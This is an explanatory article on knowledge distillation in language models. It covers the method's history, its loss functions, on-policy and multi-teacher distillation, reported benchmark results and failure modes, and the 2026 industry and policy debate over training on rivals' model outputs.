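# Distillation from stronger models: how it builds capable language models, and whether it can be avoided

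## What distillation is and where it enters training

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs may be finished answers, probabilities, written-out reasoning or grades on the student's own attempts. The teacher is usually stronger than the student and often larger. Developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own expensive models and to merge several specialised models into one. They also use it to give a new model abilities that another organisation's model has, and most of the controversy concerns this last use.

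Definitions of distillation differ in how much they assume about the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a student trains on a teacher's outputs and so imitates them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adds to its definition that the student "learns to replicate the knowledge and capabilities" of the teacher, with minimal loss of performance. The procedural definition is safer because how much a student acquires from its teacher varies from case to case and needs to be measured.

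### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

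The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. In next-token prediction, the basic form of training, a program feeds the model existing text and compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

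Ordinary text shows only one next word at each position, but a teacher can also show how likely the alternatives were. *AI Essentials*, an explainer from the startup advocacy group Engine, gives the example of a teacher that assigns "flower" a 50% chance of being the next word, "tree" 40% and "house" 10%. A student that sees all three probabilities learns that "tree" was nearly as likely as "flower" and "house" much less likely, which it couldn't learn from the word "flower" alone.

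### The stages of training and the teacher's place in them

Developers train a model in stages and can use a teacher at any of them. Pre-training comes first and uses the most data and computing power. For weeks or months, the model predicts tokens in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

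At this stage a teacher can supply probabilities for each token of ordinary text, or it can write the text itself. Microsoft used machine-written text to train phi-1, a small programming model from 2023. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), the developers had a language model write about a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, varying the topics and function names in their requests to keep the material diverse. Phi-1 beat nearly all open models on two programming benchmarks, although it was a tenth of their size and its dataset was a hundredth the size of theirs. The result covers only programming, but it shows that a teacher can supply training text as well as refine a finished model.

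Many developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, typically with a lot of code, mathematics and long documents. A teacher can write worked problems for this stage or rewrite web pages into clearer prose. The boundaries between stages are not fixed. Bengio and colleagues do not treat mid-training as a separate stage, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) groups it with supervised fine-tuning as the step after pre-training.

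Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to reproduce example answers token by token, which turns it into a model that responds to requests. People can write the examples, but a teacher writes them faster and far more cheaply. In the simplest case, the developer collects questions and the teacher answers them. The developer can also show the teacher a few sample questions and have it generate thousands more, or give it only a list of topics. Xu and colleagues warn that generated questions tend to resemble one another, and that the process can amplify biases in the samples. The examples may also include reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer.

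In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, for instance when its code passes a set of tests. A teacher can write solutions for a cold start, a first round of fine-tuning that makes the later trial and error productive. It can also rank the student's answers or score each token in them, and developers call this token-level scoring on-policy distillation. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which an auxiliary model, the discriminator, learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and the student trains until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. When a teacher only grades, the student's training data may contain no text written by the teacher, even though the teacher's judgements shaped the result.

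### Whose teacher, and how much access

In-house distillation uses the developer's own teacher model, while third-party distillation uses another organisation's. In-house distillation is routine among leading developers, although news coverage concentrates on third-party cases. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reviewed recent training reports in *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) and found in-house distillation throughout the year's major releases. Google followed the traditional pattern with Gemma 3, training it partly on the outputs of a larger model.

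The newer pattern addresses a problem with RL, where skills from one round of training tend to fade during the next. For DeepSeek-V4, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, then trained a single student to learn from all of them. Nvidia used more than ten such experts as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The experts are usually the same size as the student and descend from the same base model, so they are stronger than the student only in their own fields. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, gives its Composer 2.5 model a hint about the behaviour it wants, then trains the model to behave that way without the hint.

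A model's owner may permit third parties to distil it. Some owners publish their weights under licences that allow distillation, and Quanta Magazine reported in July 2025 that Google, OpenAI and Amazon offer it as a service. Distillation that breaks the owner's terms is unauthorised, and US companies and officials call it "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the same methods also have benign uses. Adversarial and benign distillation differ in permission and purpose, which may not be clear from the training procedure alone.

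A developer's options also depend on how much of the teacher it can see. If it has the weights, it can read the full probability distribution at every token and the numerical states inside the network. Researchers call this white-box distillation. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet generally gets text, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) reserves the term "black-box" for training on that text alone. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, even if somebody else built it. White-box access gives richer information, but Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that students trained with it could still end up weaker, because the best teachers, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were closed.

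Some writers use "distillation" only for the white-box kind. *Quanta Magazine*, for example, wrote that the method needs access to the teacher's internals, so outsiders cannot secretly distil a closed model. This is correct under the narrow definition, but outsiders can still train on a closed model's answers, and the present dispute between companies is largely about that practice.

### From compression to acquisition

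Distillation began as a way to shrink models. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil worked with ensembles, which are groups of models that vote or average their predictions. Ensembles are accurate but large and slow. The researchers ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores and trained one small neural network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana recall in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

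Ba and Caruana's experiments show why a teacher helps. They trained a shallow network to recognise speech sounds from the original labels, and it got 23.1% of the sounds wrong. A shallow network of about the same size, trained on the same recordings but with scores from an ensemble of nine deeper networks as its targets, got 21.6% wrong. The ensemble got 18.5% wrong. A shallow network of that size could therefore achieve the better result, but the training methods of the day could not reach it from the labels alone.

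In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present name and credited Caruana's group with the earlier work. Like that group, they wanted models cheap enough to serve to many users. Their central idea was to train on soft targets, the teacher's full set of probabilities, instead of a single correct label. The teacher might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and the ratio between the two carries information about how the teacher generalises. They softened the probabilities first so that such small values would count in training.

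"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, on a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was trained with the large network's soft targets (the probabilities it assigned to each digit), it made 74. In another experiment, the student's training images included no 3s. After a single setting for that digit was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when it saw other digits, which provided information that no individual image shows.

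*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) extended distillation to the pre-training of language models. The teacher, BERT, was a Google model that filled in missing words. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT favoured "day" and "life" but gave some probability to "future", "story" and "world", and DistilBERT trained on such distributions. It had 40% fewer parameters than BERT, ran 60% faster and kept 97% of its score on a set of language tests. Sanh and colleagues also initialised the student with half of BERT's layers. When they used random weights instead, the score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed any one part of the training objective. A developer with access only to BERT's answers could not have copied its layers. Strictly speaking, DistilBERT was third-party distillation, since its makers worked at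 Hugging Face, but Google had published BERT's weights and the aim was still a smaller BERT.

The purpose of distillation changed once the strongest models were available only as paid services. Outsiders cannot compress a model whose weights they do not have, but they can ask it questions. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a paid model's output to train another model. The Stanford group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style. They collected 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter base model, on those examples for three hours on eight chips, which cost under $100.

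Five of the student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89. The test was small and covered single requests such as drafting emails, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged its limits. Alpaca often made things up, and wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The $600 paid for turning a base model, which Meta had already paid to pre-train, into something that behaved like a commercial assistant. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, saw the low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

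Later that year, Microsoft researchers trained Orca on a teacher's explanations, not just short answers. To get these explanations, they took a large public collection of language tasks and, as Xu and colleagues describe, added instructions to the teacher such as "explain like I'm five, think step-by-step". *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024) groups Orca with Alpaca as efforts to transfer proprietary models' abilities to smaller open ones. From 2025, developers extended the approach to full reasoning traces. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned small models on the worked solutions of its R1 model. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

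In 2024, Xu and colleagues listed the transfer of abilities as the main role of distillation in language models, ahead of compression and self-improvement. Distillation is still used for compression, and the UK government's *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, presents it as a way to reduce the cost and delay of running very large models.

### Two questions about avoiding distillation

For a developer, avoiding distillation means building a capable model without an outside teacher. Distilling from its own models is still allowed. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so some developer must have managed without an outside one. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a later or poorer entrant may be unable to afford. Even a developer that never queries a rival's model may still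 train on its text collected from the open web, so avoiding an outside teacher altogether is harder than deciding not to use one.

Owners of strong models want to know whether they can stop others from training on the models' outputs. OpenAI's terms already prohibited developing competing models when the Stanford group made Alpaca, and the group cited that rule as one reason to limit Alpaca to academic research. Commercial developers may be less willing to comply. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes in a commentary that distillation often does violate terms of service, but that a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current US law. The issue has since become one of national security. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House science office issued a memorandum on 23 April 2026 accusing foreign entities, principally in China, of deliberately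 distilling American models on an industrial scale.

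## How a student model learns from a teacher

Most distillation methods compute a loss, a number that measures how much the student's output differs from the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss. The methods differ in where the training text comes from and in how much of the teacher's output the developer can see.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

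$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature evens them out, which is how Hinton, Vinyals and Dean softened their teacher's targets. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$, both at the same temperature:

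$$L = \tau^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Softening also weakens the training signal, and the factor $\tau^2$ makes up for that.

In this example, the text is "The doctor wrote a" and the vocabulary is simplified to three tokens. The table shows a teacher's logits and probabilities alongside the ordinary probabilities of two partly trained students.

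| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, $\tau = 1$ | Teacher, $\tau = 2$ | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prescription | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% | 70% | 70% |
| note | 3 | 11.8% | 25.4% | 25% | 5% |
| banana | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 5% | 25% |

Suppose the training text continues with "prescription". The ordinary next-token loss depends only on the probability of that word, so both students get the same loss, $-\log 0.70 \approx 0.36$, and training lowers the probabilities of "note" and "banana" in both. The KL divergence from the teacher at $\tau = 1$ is 0.09 for student A but 0.28 for student B, which wrongly ranks "banana" above "note". Training on the teacher's probabilities moves each logit in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's. It therefore raises "note" and lowers "banana" in student B, although neither word occurs in the text. At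 $\tau = 2$, "banana" has almost ten times as much weight in the targets as at $\tau = 1$, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks very unlikely words.

Storing the teacher's probability for every token in a real vocabulary takes a lot of space. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) calculates that a single text of 1,000 tokens would need 150 million stored values for a Qwen model, whose vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. Developers therefore usually keep only the few most probable tokens at each position, which loses little of the probability. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) reports that, across 36,585 positions in text a student had written, the teacher's top choice held 93.7% of the probability on average and its top five held 99.87%.

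### Fine-tuning on sampled answers

Training on the teacher's text alone takes four steps. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer each one (once or several times), throws out bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The loss for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for each token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the answer includes a reasoning trace, the same sum runs over the trace as well.

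In principle, training on the teacher's text teaches the student the same probabilities as matching them directly. If the teacher in the example completed the sentence 1,000 times, it would write "prescription" about 876 times, "note" 118 times and "banana" 6 times, and a student trained on all the completions would learn those proportions. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. In practice, the developer pays for only a few answers per prompt, and at most positions in a long answer the student has just one sampled word to learn from.

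Filtering the teacher's answers before training changes what the student learns. For a mathematics problem, software can compare the teacher's final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. If the teacher solves a hard problem in one attempt out of four and the developer keeps only that attempt, the student trains only on the successful solution. The student's target can then be better than the teacher's average answer, but the developer discards three of the four attempts it paid for.

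Each additional example helps the student less as the dataset grows. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Further gains required multiplying the amount of data, and the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts.

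### Training on the student's own text

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers trains the student only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use the student continues its own text. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text that its training did not cover, and it may make further mistakes.

A simple worst case shows how fast this can grow. Suppose the student picks a wrong token with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that after one wrong token it goes wrong at every later step. A slip at step $t$ then spoils the remaining $T - t$ steps. Summed over a text of $T$ tokens, the expected number of bad tokens is about

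$$\varepsilon \, (T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2$$

If the student has also trained on its own flawed text and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ there too, the expected number of errors is only $\varepsilon T$. With one slip per 10,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, the worst case is about 50 bad tokens without such training and 0.1 with it. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of errors without this training but only doubles it with the training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* presents this change from quadratic to linear growth as the central benefit of the on-policy method. Thinking Machines Lab took inspiration from DAGGER, a 2010 algorithm in which a teacher evaluates the situations a student has reached through its own actions. Real models often recover from a wrong word, so the quadratic figure is an upper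 limit.

The usual loss for on-policy distillation is the reverse KL divergence:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over answers that the student itself writes. A training step goes as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
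2. The software runs the finished answers through the teacher and reads off the teacher's probability for each of the same tokens.
3. The difference between the two logarithms becomes the token's score. A token to which the student gave 50% and the teacher 1% gets a penalty of 3.9. If the teacher gave it 80%, it gets a small bonus of 0.5.
4. An RL algorithm makes tokens with good scores more probable and tokens with bad scores less probable.

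In this procedure, the teacher only scores text. It can process a finished text in a single pass, whereas generating the text would take one pass per token, so running a large teacher costs much less for scoring than for generation.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how a teacher model scored a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The scores, which come from the teacher's probabilities, penalised the tokens that began the misleading reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from what the student had already written. Each score covers one token and takes no account of later ones.

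Reversing the divergence also changes what the student learns when it can't copy the teacher exactly. For example, a teacher might give 49% to each of two good next words and 2% to a bad one. One student puts 96% on one good word and 2% on each of the others. Another puts 30% on each good word and 40% on the bad one. The ordinary (forward) KL divergence is 1.24 for the first student and 0.42 for the second, so minimising it favours the second, even though that student writes the bad word four times in ten. The reverse divergence is 0.58 for the first student and 0.90 for the second, so minimising it favours the first. A student too small to learn all of the teacher's good options does better to learn one of them well.

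The same property limits the method. A token that the student never writes gets no score, so the student cannot learn it from the reverse divergence. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tuned the student on teacher-written text first, so that it could produce new tokens, and then switched to on-policy distillation.

### Feedback per token and feedback per attempt

Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text, but a typical reward only indicates whether the attempt succeeded. That is at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is, and it does not show where a failed attempt went wrong. On-policy distillation scores every token, so longer text provides more feedback.

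Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report compares the two methods from the same starting point, and Thinking Machines Lab reproduces its figures. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

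Distillation produced the better student with a tenth of the computing time. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the exercise, its student improved from 60% to 70% on AIME'24 in about 150 training steps. The company estimated that further fine-tuning would have needed nine times as much computation if the teacher's answers were already published, and thirty times as much if the developer had to generate them. Both estimates rely on extrapolating the fine-tuning results to two million prompts.

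A second experiment isolates the effect of denser feedback. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by RL, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. RL had taken 70 steps, but the copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than ten and used 50 to 100 times less total compute. In another test, the company trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student came close to the teacher's score on AIME'24. RL on one problem would usually lead a model to memorise the answer.

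These savings don't count the compute used to train the teacher. In the 70-step experiment, somebody had already trained the teacher with RL. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation for the difference is that RL spends most of its compute searching for strategies that work, while distillation passes on the final strategy without repeating the search. So distillation saves compute for a developer who has a suitable teacher, but a developer at the frontier still has to do the search.

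More feedback is not always better, either. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that a token may get a bad score because the teacher has a different style, whereas a test of the final answer is less biased. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues estimated which change to the student would most increase its chance of success at each point, then compared it with the change the teacher's scores would produce. The two changes matched much better on failed attempts than on successful ones, where the teacher's signal tended to become noise.

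### Teachers that grade answers or write tasks

A teacher can guide training without supplying either probabilities or model answers. In one arrangement it reads two of the student's answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many such judgements and trains a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, by reducing

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

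where the function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer has a much higher score. The student then trains by RL to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In another arrangement the teacher marks answers directly against a rubric. Many developers feed such marks into Group Relative Policy Optimization, an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt:

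$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four attempts receive 2, 4, 4 and 6 points, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Training makes every token of the best attempt more probable and every token of the worst less probable, while the two attempts that match the mean have no effect. The feedback is as sparse as in other RL, but it also covers essays, advice and other work that software cannot check.

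The model being trained can also be the grader. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped separate reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model in training grades answers against rubrics. DeepSeek uses RL to train the model's grading and writing together, with only a small set of human judgements.

A teacher can also write the tasks. It might write a programming exercise and tests, which then determine the reward for the student's own attempts. A textbook chapter on synthetic data, published by Manning, lists prompts, answers, preferences and filters as things models can now generate at scale. Models became reliable at this only at a certain level of ability, which Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, places at GPT-4's class. Lambert thinks Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell short.

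### What access each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities of many candidate tokens at each position, which in practice usually means the weights |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Text only |
| On-policy distillation with full probabilities | The weights |
| On-policy distillation with sampled tokens | The probability of each token in a text that the student wrote |
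| Grading or writing tasks | Text only |

The methods in the two on-policy rows need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, whereas some paid services return probabilities for tokens that their own model has just written. Methods that compare probabilities are simplest to use when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, and *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) assumes a shared vocabulary. Hugging Face has developed a method called GOLD for teachers and students that divide text differently.

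An open-weight teacher meets every requirement in the table, while outsiders can normally use only the text-only methods with a closed one. The dense, low-compute feedback in the Qwen3 comparison is therefore mainly available to developers who distil their own models or open ones. The discriminator variant that the Frontier Model Forum describes partly gets around the limits of a closed teacher, because it trains on the student's own text and needs only written answers from the teacher.

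### Merging specialists into one model

The most prominent use of on-policy distillation in 2026 is combining specialist models into one. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists the older ways of giving one model many skills: RL on all domains at once, RL on one domain after another, or direct arithmetic on the weights of separately trained models. Several developers now also use multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

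DeepSeek gives a full description. Each DeepSeek-V4 specialist goes through fine-tuning and then RL on prompts from its own domain. DeepSeek also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for length. A single student then writes answers across all the domains and trains on a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the $N$ experts $E_1$ to $E_N$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

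The weight $w_i$ reflects the importance of each expert. The student is meant to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on code. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. The procedure entirely replaced a mixed RL stage used to train the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's full probability distributions at every position. Scoring only the token that the student picked takes less computation, but the company found that it gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Storing complete distributions from ten large teachers was infeasible, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last layer. It rebuilds the probabilities from that output during training, which requires the teachers' weights.

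Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, has nine teachers. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, all were built in-house, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. For each prompt, the student receives scores from the teacher for that domain and effort level. *Kimi K3*, another summary of the technical report, adds that Moonshot caps these scores to keep single tokens from dominating an update. Because the teachers are in-house, this stage of training does not depend on other companies' models. But a teacher may itself have begun with fine-tuning on text from elsewhere, so using in-house teachers does not show where the data for earlier stages came from.

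Other developers have made different compromises. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Only one specialist fits on the processors at a time, so the software swaps them in as needed. Each prompt goes to a single teacher, so adding teachers does not add scoring work. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven specialists and scoring with only the teacher's probability for the sampled token, which requires fewer resources but which DeepSeek rejected.

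The results are good but uneven. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student matched or beat the best specialist in most domains. MiMo's developers added a reward for correct final answers to the teachers' scores, which may be why the student could overtake its teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports weaker results from a smaller test, which used a four-billion-parameter model and four kinds of reasoning puzzle. The student quickly approached the specialists' average score of about 45 and then stopped improving. Ordinary RL on all four tasks reached about 48. A hybrid method reached about 59 by amplifying the part of the RL updates that pointed in the same direction as the specialist's own training.

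Some specialists are harder for a student to learn from than others. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student that started from the specialists' common ancestor nearly matched the finance specialist but had trouble recovering the skills of the medical and tool-use specialists, which had learned by fine-tuning. Averaging the specialists' changes into the student's weights beforehand helped a great deal and needed no extra training. *Open-MOPD* (2026) likewise found that mathematics, coding and instruction following transferred to different degrees.

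Researchers disagree about whether merging needs on-policy training. The Solar report argues that fine-tuning on specialists' text gives the student no guidance once its own errors lead it away from that text, and that a model serving every domain will suffer most. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on the specialists' text recovered their abilities about as well as the on-policy method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which combining the weights alone recovered most of the gains. This is probably because the student and its specialists descend from the same base model. Their text is similar to begin with, so the student seldom strays far enough for errors to compound. The quadratic worst case should matter more when the teacher is an unrelated model.

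### Where on-policy and self-distillation fail

The best-documented failures involve long reasoning. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into students of 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and tracked whether they solved mathematics problems and whether they finished their reasoning. Before distillation, the students finished in 65%, 46% and 61% of attempts, from largest to smallest. Late in training, they finished in 23%, 6% and 2%. The remaining attempts continued until they hit the length limit, often after the student had written the correct value.

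This happens because the teacher scores the marker that ends the reasoning only where the student writes it. When a student stopped on a wrong answer, training tended to remove that stop. In a typical answer that ran on, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so training didn't teach the student a better place to stop. The 4B student had been right in about half the cases where it stopped, and it kept some of those stops, while the 0.6B student had been right in only 4%. Students that answered without a separate reasoning phase did not have this problem.

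In the same experiments, on-policy distillation mostly made students more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes. Before distillation, each student made 32 or 48 attempts at each benchmark problem. In all 27 comparisons, its average success on a single attempt after distillation was below the share of problems it had solved at least once before. Problems that a student had never solved before contributed at most an eighth of the improvement. The share of problems that a student could solve at least once grew clearly in two cases. On AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark, it rose from 40% to 70% for the 4B student with a reasoning phase. On GSM8K-200, a set of school-level word problems, it rose from 74.5% to 94.5% for a 0.6B student that had only been pre-trained, because the student learned to write its answer down. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*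 concludes that successful distillation also requires the teacher and student to have compatible ways of reasoning, and that a higher-scoring teacher is not enough unless it has abilities the student's training lacked.

Self-distillation can damage a model that already reasons well. In the form that has attracted the most interest, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the solution to the problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues tried this on five open reasoning models and tested them on three mathematics competitions (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). All five got worse, though Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and OLMo-7B-Think fell the least, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

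Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B suggest that including the solution in the teacher's prompt lowers the student's score. The score rose to 39.2% with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, that was not given the solution, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher was given it. A teacher that has the solution gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which reasoning models use when they begin to check their work, so the students learned to write fewer of them. The students did as well as before, or better, with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but did worse when allowed more than 30,000.

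The damage was milder when the teacher received only the final answer, and it disappeared for Qwen3-4B when the model trained with its reasoning phase turned off. Cursor's use of short hints in Composer 2.5 may therefore be safer than training on full solutions.

Distilling from an earlier version of a model can preserve its behaviour better than fine-tuning it on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, and its score on a test of instruction following dropped from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised that score to 83%, while the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. When the company instead fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own output, instruction following declined at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that this happens because each batch differs slightly from the model's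 true distribution, so the first updates move the model away from the version that wrote the data. After that, it is in effect training on another model's text, and errors build up as they do in any off-policy method.

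## The case for training on a stronger model's outputs

Supporters of third-party distillation point out that another organisation has already paid for the long search that produced the teacher's abilities. A newcomer who repeats the search pays again for solutions that the teacher could output. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes this point about post-training, where a strong teacher lets a developer replace some costly discovery with cheaper learning. Supporters add that a team with a usable model attracts users early and can learn from what they do with it. They also argue that people have always built on earlier knowledge, whether it came from a book, a rival's product or a model.

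### Learning from models as ordinary practice

Researchers who build open models tend to regard distillation as a routine tool. Lambert (2026), who used to work at the research institute Ai2, wrote in June that distillation is a general post-training technique. He thinks the large laboratories use the word more narrowly, for the problem of some customers jailbreaking their APIs, the paid interfaces to closed models. He treats how much distillation helps as a separate question. Lambert has a stake in this, since he lists a diverse ecosystem of open models among the goals of his newsletter, *Interconnects*.

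Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the broader argument in July 2026 that learning from AI and other sources of knowledge is "fundamental to intelligence". In that interview, for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he said he wanted American companies to be free to use Chinese open models but thought companies should face consequences for violating contracts or privacy. In September, according to the French-language article *Pour Jensen Huang, la distillation de modèles d'IA*, he described distillation as competition and argued that companies may test one another's products as much as they like. Nvidia would gain if his view prevailed, because he expects cheap models to increase demand for chips.

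The same position received wide industry support in an open letter of 24 July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The original version has 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including the open research group EleutherAI but not Anthropic.

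Most of the letter is about open-weight models, but one paragraph defends distillation as "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation". In the version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page, the signers place distillation in a long tradition of improving on existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and ask policymakers to address these with targeted legal and commercial measures. The signers did not define "unlawful", so it is unclear whether breaking a company's terms of service counts. That may be why OpenAI, whose terms prohibit using its outputs to build competing models, could sign alongside companies that want more freedom to distil.

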